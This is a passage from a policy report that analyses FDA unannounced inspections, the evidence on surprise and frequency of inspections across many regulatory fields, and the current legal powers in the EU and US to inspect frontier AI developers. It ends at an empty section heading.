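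An FDA official later confirmed that the agency made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* (November 2026).

Miller and Zeta call unannounced inspections a more effective tool for assessing quality, but give no results to support this. The FDA has expanded these inspections before finishing the study meant to test them. That is defensible if the goal is to treat foreign and American factories alike, because that goal doesn't depend on how many extra violations inspectors find. But the expansion could make the study harder to finish. The pilot needs about 250 visits with eight weeks' notice, and in fiscal 2026 the India office had made only about ten announced visits of any kind by August. The FDA will have to rely on inspectors from the United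 States for most of the preannounced group, or accept a smaller group.

### Selection of factories

If the FDA published a higher rate of serious findings for unannounced visits, readers would still have to check that the announced and unannounced visits were to similar factories before attributing the difference to surprise.

Selection could easily have produced the result of the 2014 pilot. Suppose 10% of ordinary factories and 30% of suspect ones get an official action verdict, whether or not they have any warning. If a fifth of inspections are at suspect factories, the overall rate is 14%. If the FDA raises that share to three-fifths for a pilot, the rate becomes 22%. That is an increase of 57%, or "almost 60%", even though surprise had no effect. These numbers are invented, but if the House committee is right that the FDA picked factories it already distrusted, selection probably explains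 part of the rise.

During the pandemic, a change in the mix of inspections was enough to more than double the rate of official action verdicts. In fiscal 2021, 30% of the FDA's drug inspections ended in such a verdict, compared with 13% in fiscal 2019, although the number of these verdicts did not increase. The agency was announcing all its inspections at the time, so surprise can't have been the reason. It had postponed most routine visits, so for-cause inspections, which are more likely to find serious problems, made up a much larger share of those it still carried out. The rate rose much more than Eban reports for the India pilot.

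The current pilot should be less vulnerable to this, because it includes only routine inspections. The FDA could still bias the results if it chose the factories it was most worried about for unannounced visits.

### Differences between inspectors

FDA inspectors differ so much in what they report that the choice of inspector could matter as much as the amount of notice. The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) analysed the agency's inspections in India and China from January 2014 to April 2024, looking only at inspectors who had made at least ten in one of the two countries. It found that:

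- Sixteen inspectors reported problems on every inspection they made in India, more than 325 in total.
- Two inspectors found nothing in India in 24 inspections between them.
- One inspector found nothing on 20 of 23 inspections in China, but reported problems on almost half of his or her American inspections in the same period.
- Three inspectors with a reputation for thoroughness found nothing on 7 to 11% of their inspections in China and on at most 10% in India.

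If every inspection in India had an even chance of finding a problem, two inspectors would find nothing in 24 visits about once in 17 million tries. That is far too unlikely to be luck, even allowing for the committee having picked out the most extreme cases.

The committee suspected large differences in skill and thoroughness among inspectors, and said it was considering whether bribery or fraud played a part. Its letter contains no direct evidence of bribery. Some inspectors may also have been sent mostly to better factories, and the committee's figures do not adjust for this. That explanation is weaker for the inspector who found so little in China, because it would require those factories to be much better than the American ones, which the FDA's other data make doubtful.

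This variation could easily distort a comparison of notice periods. Suppose strict inspectors report problems on 95% of visits and lenient ones on 30%, regardless of notice. If strict inspectors make 60% of the unannounced visits and 40% of the preannounced ones, the FDA would find problems on 69% of unannounced visits and 56% of preannounced ones. The 13-percentage-point gap would look like a benefit of surprise.

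A problem like this is quite likely in the FDA's ordinary records, because inspectors in the local offices have usually given much less notice than those who travel from the United States. In the pilot, the agency could avoid the problem by having the same inspectors make both kinds of visit, or by comparing each inspector's unannounced visits with the same inspector's preannounced ones.

The two-person teams raise a similar difficulty. If two inspectors each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a serious fault, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them will notice it. Unless the FDA also sends two people on the preannounced visits, the pilot will measure the combined effect of surprise and a second inspector.

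### Changes over time

Comparing inspections from before and after a policy change is risky because other things change too. The 2014 pilot started just after the Ranbaxy guilty plea, when the FDA had strong reason to look harder for falsified data in India. The India office had a new head, and the agency adopted briefings from colleagues before each inspection, which it considered one of the initiative's useful lessons. Any of these might have increased the number of serious findings.

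The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to notice. According to the House committee's 2024 letter, 39.7% of for-cause inspections in the Asia-Pacific region led to an official action verdict in 2019, but only 17.8% did in 2023, after the FDA started its current pilot. This drop alone doesn't show that unannounced inspections find fewer problems. The committee suggested that the agency had become afraid of causing drug shortages, and the mix of for-cause inspections may also have changed.

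The current pilot avoids most of this trouble if both groups of inspections take place over the same period, but so far they haven't fully overlapped. The FDA had completed so few preannounced inspections by May 2024 that most of them will take place in later years than many of the unannounced ones. Meanwhile, the agency has laid off staff, changed its leadership and started one-day screening visits to drug factories that its AI system rates as low-risk, as Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026) reports. The evaluators should exclude those short visits, since they are likely to produce few serious findings, announced or not.

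### Is the pilot large enough?

Even a well-balanced comparison could miss a real effect. Suppose 13% of preannounced inspections end in an official action verdict, the rate for all FDA drug inspections in fiscal 2019, and surprise raises this by 60%, to about 21%. With 250 inspections in each group, the pilot would have roughly a 65% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. With the 110 and 32 inspections that the FDA had started by May 2024, the chance would have been about 20%. Analyzing India or China alone would lower the chance further, because each country has only some of the inspections.

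A finding of no significant difference would therefore not show that surprise is useless. The FDA could learn more from the same visits by counting inspectors' written observations, which are much more common than official action verdicts. It could also look separately at observations of problems that a factory could have hidden with a few weeks' notice, such as backdated forms.

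## Do surprise and frequency change what inspectors find and how firms behave?

Firms, hospitals and local governments behave better when they expect to be checked, and some can hide many faults with little more than an hour's warning. It is less clear how much more inspectors find by arriving unannounced. The most rigorous comparison, a randomised trial in Danish hospitals, found no significant difference between announced and unannounced inspections. More frequent inspections have also achieved less than one might expect. None of this evidence comes from the FDA or from clinical trial sites.

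### What it takes to deter a violation

Suppose a firm gains g from a violation that nobody detects, and loses L if the regulator catches it. The regulator inspects the firm with probability q, and an inspector who visits finds the violation with probability s, the detection rate. The chance of getting caught is qs, so the firm's expected gain from the violation is (1 − qs)g − qsL. A firm that cares only about money will comply when this is zero or less, which means when:

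qs ≥ g / (g + L)

The FDA inspects about 1% of trial sites. If inspectors find 80% of violations, the chance of getting caught is 0.8%, and the loss from getting caught must be about 124 times the gain from a violation to deter it. If advance notice halves the detection rate to 40%, the loss must be about 249 times the gain.

| Chance of inspection | Detection rate | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
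|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 124 |
| 1% | 40% | 249 |
| 2% | 40% | 124 |
| 2% | 80% | 62 |
| 10% | 80% | 12 |

Advance notice that halves the chance of detection therefore doubles the penalty needed to deter fraud, as cancelling half the inspections would. To deter a clinic that could make $10,000 by inventing a few participants, the penalty would have to be about $1.2 million without notice and $2.5 million with it. A doctor might consider a prison sentence or the end of a research career as bad as losing that much, but few fines are that large.

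The condition only describes doctors who would be tempted to invent data, and most don't even when they could get away with it. It also assumes that the site knows its chance of inspection and that only inspectors could expose a violation. If there were also a 5% chance that an employee would expose it, the loss would only have to be about 16 times the gain, even at 1% coverage. Complaints from staff may therefore deter more misconduct than inspections do.

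### Why inspectors should randomise

Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when they began analysing how to verify arms control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In these games, an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may gain by breaking the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), to detect any that still occur as quickly and reliably as possible.

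Suppose an agency can visit only one of two clinics each year. If it always visits the first, the second can cheat safely. If it alternates, each clinic can cheat in its year off. But if the agency tosses a coin every year, each clinic always faces a 50% chance of a visit. That is enough to deter cheating if inspectors never miss a violation and a clinic would lose at least as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected.

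Even with random inspections, some cheating continues in the simplest version of the game, because the agency also needs a reason to keep inspecting. If every clinic complied, inspections would look like a waste of money, but if the agency stopped them, clinics would have a reason to cheat again. The agency can prevent this cycle by publicly committing to a minimum inspection rate and keeping only the dates and targets secret. In 2007, the FDA declined to make such a commitment for clinical trials.

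### When it is better to announce the checks

Secrecy can weaken deterrence when inspections are very rare. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school exams with speed traps. If there are few police, Lazear argues, it is better to tell drivers where the police are, because at least nobody will speed on those roads. If there are many police, or the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding, secrecy works better because drivers will slow down everywhere.

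Whether secrecy improves compliance depends on how many rules an inspector can check. Suppose a firm obeys a rule only if the chance of a check is at least 10%, and an inspector has time to check 5 of 100 rules. If the inspector keeps the choice secret, each rule has a 5% chance of a check and the firm ignores them all. If the inspector names the five rules in advance, the firm obeys those five. With time to check 20 rules, secrecy is better, because each rule has a 20% chance of a check and the firm obeys all 100 instead of only the 20 named.

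The inspector can do better still by mixing the two approaches. If the inspector announces that the five checks will come from a certain group of 50 rules, each rule in the group has a 10% chance of a check, and the firm obeys all 50. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, similarly show that occasional periods of intense surveillance can be part of the best policing strategy, and find support for the theory in Belgian data on speeding.

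The Dutch healthcare inspectorate already works in a similar way. According to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, it announces that it will make several visits in the coming months on a theme such as hygiene in operating theatres, but it usually doesn't announce the individual visits.

Lazear's argument only works if the announcement comes before the behaviour the inspector wants to influence. A clinic that learns at the start of a trial that inspectors will check consent forms can take more care over consent. If it learns this two weeks before an inspection, after the trial has ended, it can only tidy the forms. Announcing the checks also means the inspector will learn less about everything else.

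### What a firm can fix before the inspector arrives

Surprise should matter most for faults that a firm can quickly correct or hide, and least for faults that take a long time to repair or that remain in old records nobody can alter without leaving a trace. This is an inference, but some of the field studies let us test it.

The most direct test comes from Las Vegas, where many casinos, hotels and shopping malls house several restaurants. A health inspector who visits one restaurant often goes on to others in the same building. The first gets no warning, but the others can learn that an inspector is there, and have an average of 84 minutes to prepare. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) compares each restaurant's results when it was inspected first in the building with its results when it was inspected after others, using 8,375 routine inspections of 1,312 restaurants between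 2014 and early 2020.

Restaurants received 21% more penalty points when they came first. Inspectors also cited them for 31% more critical violations, the category most closely linked to food poisoning. The difference depended heavily on the type of fault:

- Lapses that a manager can stop with a reminder, such as staff not washing their hands, were 26% more common in surprise inspections.
- In a broader group that included faults such as dirty surfaces and badly stored food, the difference was 18%.
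- For faults that nobody can repair in a day, such as bad plumbing, broken refrigerators and pests, it was only 5%, which is statistically close to zero.

This is what the inference predicts. The order of inspections was not random, so inspectors may have started with the restaurants they trusted least. They may also have become less thorough as they got tired. But the results barely changed when Makofske accounted for each restaurant's previous score, or left out later inspections that began more than an hour into the inspector's shift. Neither explanation would account for the small difference in slow repairs.

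The study also points to a problem with choosing inspection targets by their past results. A restaurant with a bad record may simply have had less warning than its neighbours. A regulator that uses inspection history to choose trial sites or factories could be misled in the same way if some of them got much more notice than others.

Finnish inspections of food production plants show larger differences. According to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, 16.2% of unannounced inspections ended in a C, a poor grade, compared with 6.5% of announced ones. The biggest relative gap was for failing to display the previous inspection report, a problem that takes a minute to fix. Poor grades for this were almost twelve times as common on unannounced visits, although they were rare on both kinds (1.1% unannounced, 0.1% announced). For hygiene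 in storage areas, the figures were 5.0% and 0.6%.

These gaps probably overstate the effect of surprise, because inspectors may prefer to arrive unannounced at plants they distrust. Dairies, an exception, did slightly better on unannounced visits, with 68.1% receiving the top grade compared with 66.1% on announced ones. Perhaps their hygiene depends more on fixed equipment and routines, but the inspectors may also have chosen different dairies for the two kinds of visit.

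### Hospitals and nursing homes

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) avoided the selection problem by assigning hospitals at random. The researchers invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark. Of the 23 that took part, 12 received an unannounced visit and 11 an announced one. To keep the visits a surprise, the researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would happen in the two days before. For the unannounced group, the inspectors arrived about three months early.

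Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked each department they visited against up to 113 indicators, on subjects from management to patient identification and safe surgery. They made 16,202 measurements and found shortcomings in 4.0% of those on unannounced visits and 3.5% of those on announced ones. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on the standards most important for patient safety.

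This is good evidence that surprise did not reveal a large hidden problem in Danish hospitals, but it doesn't show that surprise had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 points fewer shortcomings on unannounced visits to 2.5 points more. An increase of 2.5 points would be about 70% of the rate in the announced group, so the trial can't exclude a relative effect as large as the one in Las Vegas. Measurements from the same hospital were also much more alike than the researchers had assumed when planning the trial (a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.01), so the 16,202 measurements provided far less information than the same number of independent measurements would have.

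The hospitals also had little reason to prepare. The researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation, the official certificate that a hospital meets certain standards. Danish doctors were already complaining about accreditation paperwork. Some managers given a date may have ignored it, in which case the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. A company that stands to lose access to the American market, or a doctor who might go to prison, would be more likely to use the warning to prepare.

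Ehlers and colleagues cite an earlier pilot in two Australian accreditation programmes, which suggested that more organisations would fail with only short notice. Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessments compulsory for all its hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Short notice in Australia can mean 48 hours, which would count as unannounced in the FDA's current pilot.

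Dutch researchers inspected the same nursing homes twice, first without notice and later with it. *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reports that the unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but gave inspectors a better view of residents' care. Announced visits were better for assessing how the home was organised. This is roughly what one would expect, since staff can change how they treat residents while an inspector watches, but not how the whole home is run. The order of the visits weakens the comparison, because the inspectors already knew each home by the announced visit and may have found problems more easily.

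Even an unannounced inspector may not see how a site normally operates. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice, but everyone there knows about the visit once it begins. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patient outcomes at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, using about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

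Of patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

The overall result only just reached statistical significance, and Barnett and colleagues found no change in infections or other measures that might explain it. If the effect is real, hospital staff can give better care than they normally do, and they give it when an inspector is on the ward. Records from before the visit don't have this problem, so an inspector who wants to know about ordinary care should read them as well as watch the staff.

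### Unannounced but predictable

Unannounced inspections can still be easy to predict. American nursing homes receive a surprise inspection about once a year, and 74% of these visits come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) used daily payroll records and patient assessments to measure how much effort the homes put into care between inspections. Effort was low just after an inspection, when another was very unlikely, and rose as the next one became due. Patients were more likely to die when effort was low.

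The researchers then built a model of the homes' behaviour to simulate other timetables. In the model, the threat of inspection currently saves 886 lives a year. Making the timing unpredictable, without adding any inspections, would save 10% more lives, about the same gain as from 10% more inspections. A perfectly regular timetable would save 12.9% fewer.

Unpredictable timing helps because homes try much harder when the risk of inspection rises above zero, but further increases have less effect. A steady moderate risk therefore produces more effort over the year than eight months of almost no risk followed by four months of high risk. But some homes will, by chance, go a long time without a visit, and Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the regulator would have 2.7% less information about quality in an average week. These figures depend on the model, since no regulator has tried the change.

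Researchers found that the timing of FDA inspections of drug factories is partly predictable too. Trial sites don't get regular inspections, so their main clue that one may be coming is the sponsor's application to market the drug.

Inspections can be useful even when firms prepare for them. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (2025), Chen and Dillender show that nursing homes hire more and better staff around an inspection, admit fewer patients and temporarily discharge more of them. Nearly all of this stops as soon as the inspection is over. Yet patients who went to homes with higher inspection ratings were less likely to die. Chen and Dillender conclude that the ratings give little information about how good a home normally is, but do help to identify which homes are better than others. An announced inspection may therefore be useful for ranking firms, if the bad ones can't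 prepare much more effectively than the good ones.

Air pollution monitoring is an example of checks made on publicly known dates. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency let many monitoring stations measure small airborne particles only once every six days, and it published the dates a year in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution near 1,193 of these stations on the other five days.

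Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap was over 7% where the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero where the air had been clean. It disappeared when a station closed, and did not appear around stations that measured every day. On monitored days, local governments were also 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. The areas most at risk of breaking the rules thus seem to have made the most use of the timetable.

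Measuring every third day reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou found signs that some places still took advantage of the schedule. Measuring daily instead of every sixth day produces six times as many measurements for only about twice the cost ($41,000 a year per station against $21,000, in figures from 1993). Most inspections don't become cheaper per visit like this, because each visit needs an inspector's time.

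Keeping the dates secret would not help if the monitored party could switch off the monitor, and local agencies run many of the stations themselves. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors for suspicious gaps in their data. They found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that seemed to shut down strategically, so missing records can be as informative as bad ones.

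### More frequent inspections

Two field experiments suggest that doubling the number of inspections often achieves less than doubling the detection rate, although the two have the same effect in the deterrence condition.

For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly. The researchers think this was mainly because many of the extra visits went to factories that weren't heavy polluters.

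When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In simulations, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections, even though Duflo and colleagues judged its information about the factories to be poor.

This is consistent with the case for randomising, because a regulator can give suspicious firms a higher chance of inspection and still choose the dates at random. It should also keep some chance of a visit for every firm, since a firm that knows it looks respectable could otherwise cheat safely. The experiment also fits the deterrence condition. If a factory's chance of getting caught is far below the level needed to deter it, doubling that chance may change nothing.

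In Chile, more frequent inspections were less effective. The government bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce, but market vendors often ignore the ban. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly varied which markets government inspectors visited, how often they went and how predictable their schedule was. To learn whether vendors sold hake when no inspector was present, the researchers sent people posing as customers to ask for it.

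The inspections reduced illegal hake sales overall. But when they followed a predictable schedule, they became less effective over time, as vendors learned to sell on other days and in other markets. Frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones, because vendors learned something about how the inspectors worked from each visit. According to a summary from the Cato Institute, *Slippery Fish*, many vendors sold the hake from a hidden supply, or kept it on ice and claimed that it dated from August, when it was still legal.

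In terms of the deterrence condition, each extra visit raised the chance of inspection but lowered the detection rate. A vendor who noticed that inspectors never opened the coolers at the back of the stall had little to fear from further inspections. Changing what inspectors check, as well as when they come, may solve this. J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* describes infrequent, unpredictable visits as the most cost-effective strategy in the experiment, and reports that the fisheries agency has since made its inspections less predictable.

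Moving inspections around can also help. In Rajasthan, India, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, by Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, compared drink-driving checkpoints that rotated among three locations with checkpoints that stayed at the best one. The rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17%. Drivers can avoid a checkpoint if they know where it is. A clinical trial site can't move its records so easily, but it can learn which ones inspectors usually read.

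### Old records and longer notice

None of these studies tested the second half of the inference, that surprise matters little for what old records show. The Las Vegas study found that a short warning made almost no difference to problems that take a long time to repair. But staff can falsify a patient's chart in a way they can't falsify a broken refrigerator. Whether notice matters for a trial site probably depends on how easily its staff could alter records without being detected, and on how much they would gain by it.

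The length of the warning also matters. Restaurants in Las Vegas had about an hour and a half, long enough to clean a counter but not to replace the plumbing. The FDA has often given foreign drug factories 12 weeks, which would give a restaurant time to do both. Long notice should therefore affect more kinds of fault than short notice, although some of the repairs it prompts will be real and lasting.

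Most of the studies also measured either what inspectors found or how firms behaved, but not both. The Danish trial tested detection during a single visit, so it could not test one of the main arguments for unannounced inspections, that hospitals would give better care all year round if every inspection were a surprise. The nursing-home and pollution studies measured behaviour between visits, and they support unpredictable inspections more strongly than the Danish trial does.

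### The costs of surprise

Surprise visits sometimes fail because a site is closed or the right people are away, so their value depends on how much more they detect when they succeed. In Las Vegas, surprise raised penalty points by 21%. If it raised the detection rate by the same amount, surprise visits would lose their advantage once more than about 17% of them failed, assuming that a failed visit costs as much as a successful one. If surprise doubled the detection rate, half of the visits could fail before the agency was worse off.

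The number of inspectors each visit requires can matter more than the number of visits that fail. The FDA sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit in its current pilot. If one inspector could make the same visit with notice, the unannounced visit would have to find twice as many problems to match it per inspector.

In Las Vegas, making every inspection a complete surprise would require a separate trip for each restaurant. Makofske suggests sending several inspectors to the same building to start at different restaurants at the same time, which the health district already does occasionally. The same approach might work at a hospital that runs several trials, where inspecting one research team will quickly alert the others.

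Absent staff and disturbed care, the obvious worries when inspecting a hospital unannounced, caused little trouble in Denmark. The inspectors reported no shortage of time, records or staff on unannounced visits, and hospital employees reacted positively. Announced inspections can also be a burden, because staff may spend weeks preparing instead of treating patients. Klerks and colleagues found evidence that unannounced inspections reduced the burden on Dutch nursing homes.

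These findings may not carry over to small clinics. A large hospital always has somebody on duty who can find a chart, but a trial site may depend on one doctor and one research nurse. The Danish visits also had no consequences for the hospitals, and people are probably less welcoming to an inspector who can end their careers.

Surprise can also damage cooperation, though the evidence for this is thin. *What Lies Behind Successful Regulation?* reports that staff at Kenyan health facilities compared the old system of inspections to "police raids" and were much more positive about a reformed system in which inspectors explained what they were doing and answered questions. But the reform changed the inspectors' manner and training, and inspectors can be polite without giving notice, so the study is better evidence about how inspectors should behave than about whether they should announce visits.

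Finally, a regulator that gives no notice loses any improvements that a warning would have prompted. Norwegian researchers interviewed staff at six healthcare organisations awaiting inspections. *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care* reports that the effect of the wait seemed to depend on how engaged the leaders were. The researchers had no data on whether the organisations' changes improved patients' care. A regulator can still prompt some of these improvements by announcing well in advance which subjects it will inspect, as the Dutch inspectorate does, without saying where or when.

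## Who can inspect AI developers today, and on what terms?

As of December 2026, the European Commission has a stronger legal right to examine AI models than any authority in the United States or Britain. It can demand documents and direct access to a model, and fine a developer that refuses. But it has to make a written request with a deadline, and its rules on AI models don't let it enter a developer's offices. American state laws mostly require developers to publish and report information. A bill before Congress would add regular checks by private inspectors. Without such legal powers, outsiders can usually examine a leading model or its test records only if the developer agrees.

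### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. The Commission, which is the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. It has four main powers:

- *Article 91*: request documents and information from the developer
- *Article 92*: evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so
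- *Article 93*: require the developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- *Article 101*: fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The rules for developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report. The Commission can fine developers for breaking the rules and for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

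Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. When checking compliance, the Commission is supposed to request documents before it asks for access to the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of access. The Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) and the computers that host it. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, or more. Inspectors may also change the system's state while they use the model, which lets them run experiments instead of just reading the developer's results.

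The developer always gets some notice. A request for access must state its legal basis, its purpose, the reasons for it, the deadline and the fines for refusing, according to the text of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The regulation sets no minimum period, so the Commission could presumably set a short deadline in an urgent case. But it must take the developer's interests into account, and it can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons.

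The Commission can keep part of an evaluation secret even after announcing it. It can require the developer to switch off any logging that would record how evaluators use the model, so the developer would know a test was under way but not what the evaluators asked. Similarly, an FDA inspector announces the date of a visit but not which patients' charts to prepare.

The Commission can't turn up at a developer's offices under Article 92, although it can make surprise inspections ("dawn raids") in competition cases. The rules may differ for finished products such as chatbots. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave the AI Office the powers of a product-safety authority over AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model. Under the EU's general law on product checks, those powers include unannounced visits. It is unclear to what extent such a visit could cover the company's records of testing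 the model.

The Commission has begun using its powers. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission does not appear to have ordered access to a model or fined a developer under these rules yet. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman, asked in September about recent incidents with OpenAI's agents, pointed out that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

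Staff numbers may limit how often it does any of this. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about a third as many people as the FDA had inspecting research, but there are far fewer developers of leading models than trial sites. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced people, because many who know how to test leading models have worked with the companies that make them.

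The AI Office also accepts complaints from the public, from companies that build on another developer's model, and from whistleblowers. Inspectors could use these complaints to decide where to look, as with complaints about trial sites.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose information, but neither appears to give officials a right to inspect the developers' records or models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the laws' shared approach, in which developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents to the state. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

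California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

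The attorneys general of both states can subpoena records, but they first need some reason to suspect a violation. An official who reads a developer's published report is therefore in much the same position as an FDA reviewer who has a company's application but can't visit the trial site. The official can't tell from the report alone whether it leaves out a bad test result.

Illinois has a similar bill, SB 315. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, it differs from the California and New York laws mainly in requiring third-party audits.

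### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The bill would create two kinds of private inspection, depending on the developer's size.

A large developer would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would get access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The developer could require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and could restrict note-taking and copying.

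**Continuing assessments.** The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Such a developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. This inspector would judge both whether the developer had followed its own rules and whether its safeguards were good enough. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw the report.

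The bill is less clear about notice. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says verifiers will have access to records "at any time", but the bill gives them "timely access upon request". A developer could argue that a few days' wait is timely. The Commerce Department might settle this in its regulations, for example by limiting the wait to a fixed number of hours.

Commerce could also order an extra assessment to check a finding, see whether a developer had made a promised correction, or follow up on a serious incident. This resembles a for-cause inspection, except that a private verifier would carry it out. Government officials could request the verifier's unredacted report and the material behind it, but the provisions on audits and verification do not let them inspect a developer themselves.

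A developer that refused to give a verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, a year of maximum penalties would come to $365 million, or 0.9% of revenue, compared with a maximum EU fine of 3%. But the US attorney general could also ask a court to order the developer to comply, which would make it hard to refuse for long. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the penalty for ignoring that order would be up to $10 million a day.

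If Congress passed the bill, every very large developer would get at least two reports a year, whereas the FDA inspects about one trial site in a hundred. Large developers would also have to register, and Commerce would publish the list, so inspectors would have a complete catalogue of them, which the FDA still lacks for trials. However, a verifier could visit every company and still read very few of each one's records.

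Letting the developer choose and pay its inspector creates a conflict of interest. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. It also makes Commerce revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. But the bill protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main incentive to be honest.

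The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations of the same kind on AI developers. Trahan's office cites the California, New York and Illinois measures as examples of this kind of state law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a different draft bill among members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the version that Politico obtained in October. Evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess a developer and its models. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. They would have to report any listed imminent risk they found, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon, to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

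The inspections in Anthropic's leaked draft bill look broadly similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the draft has weaker controls on inspectors and gives the government less power to act on their findings. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to convince a court of an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

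Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the draft bill did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that a company that circulates a bill is in practice asking for what is in it. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

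### Voluntary testing by governments

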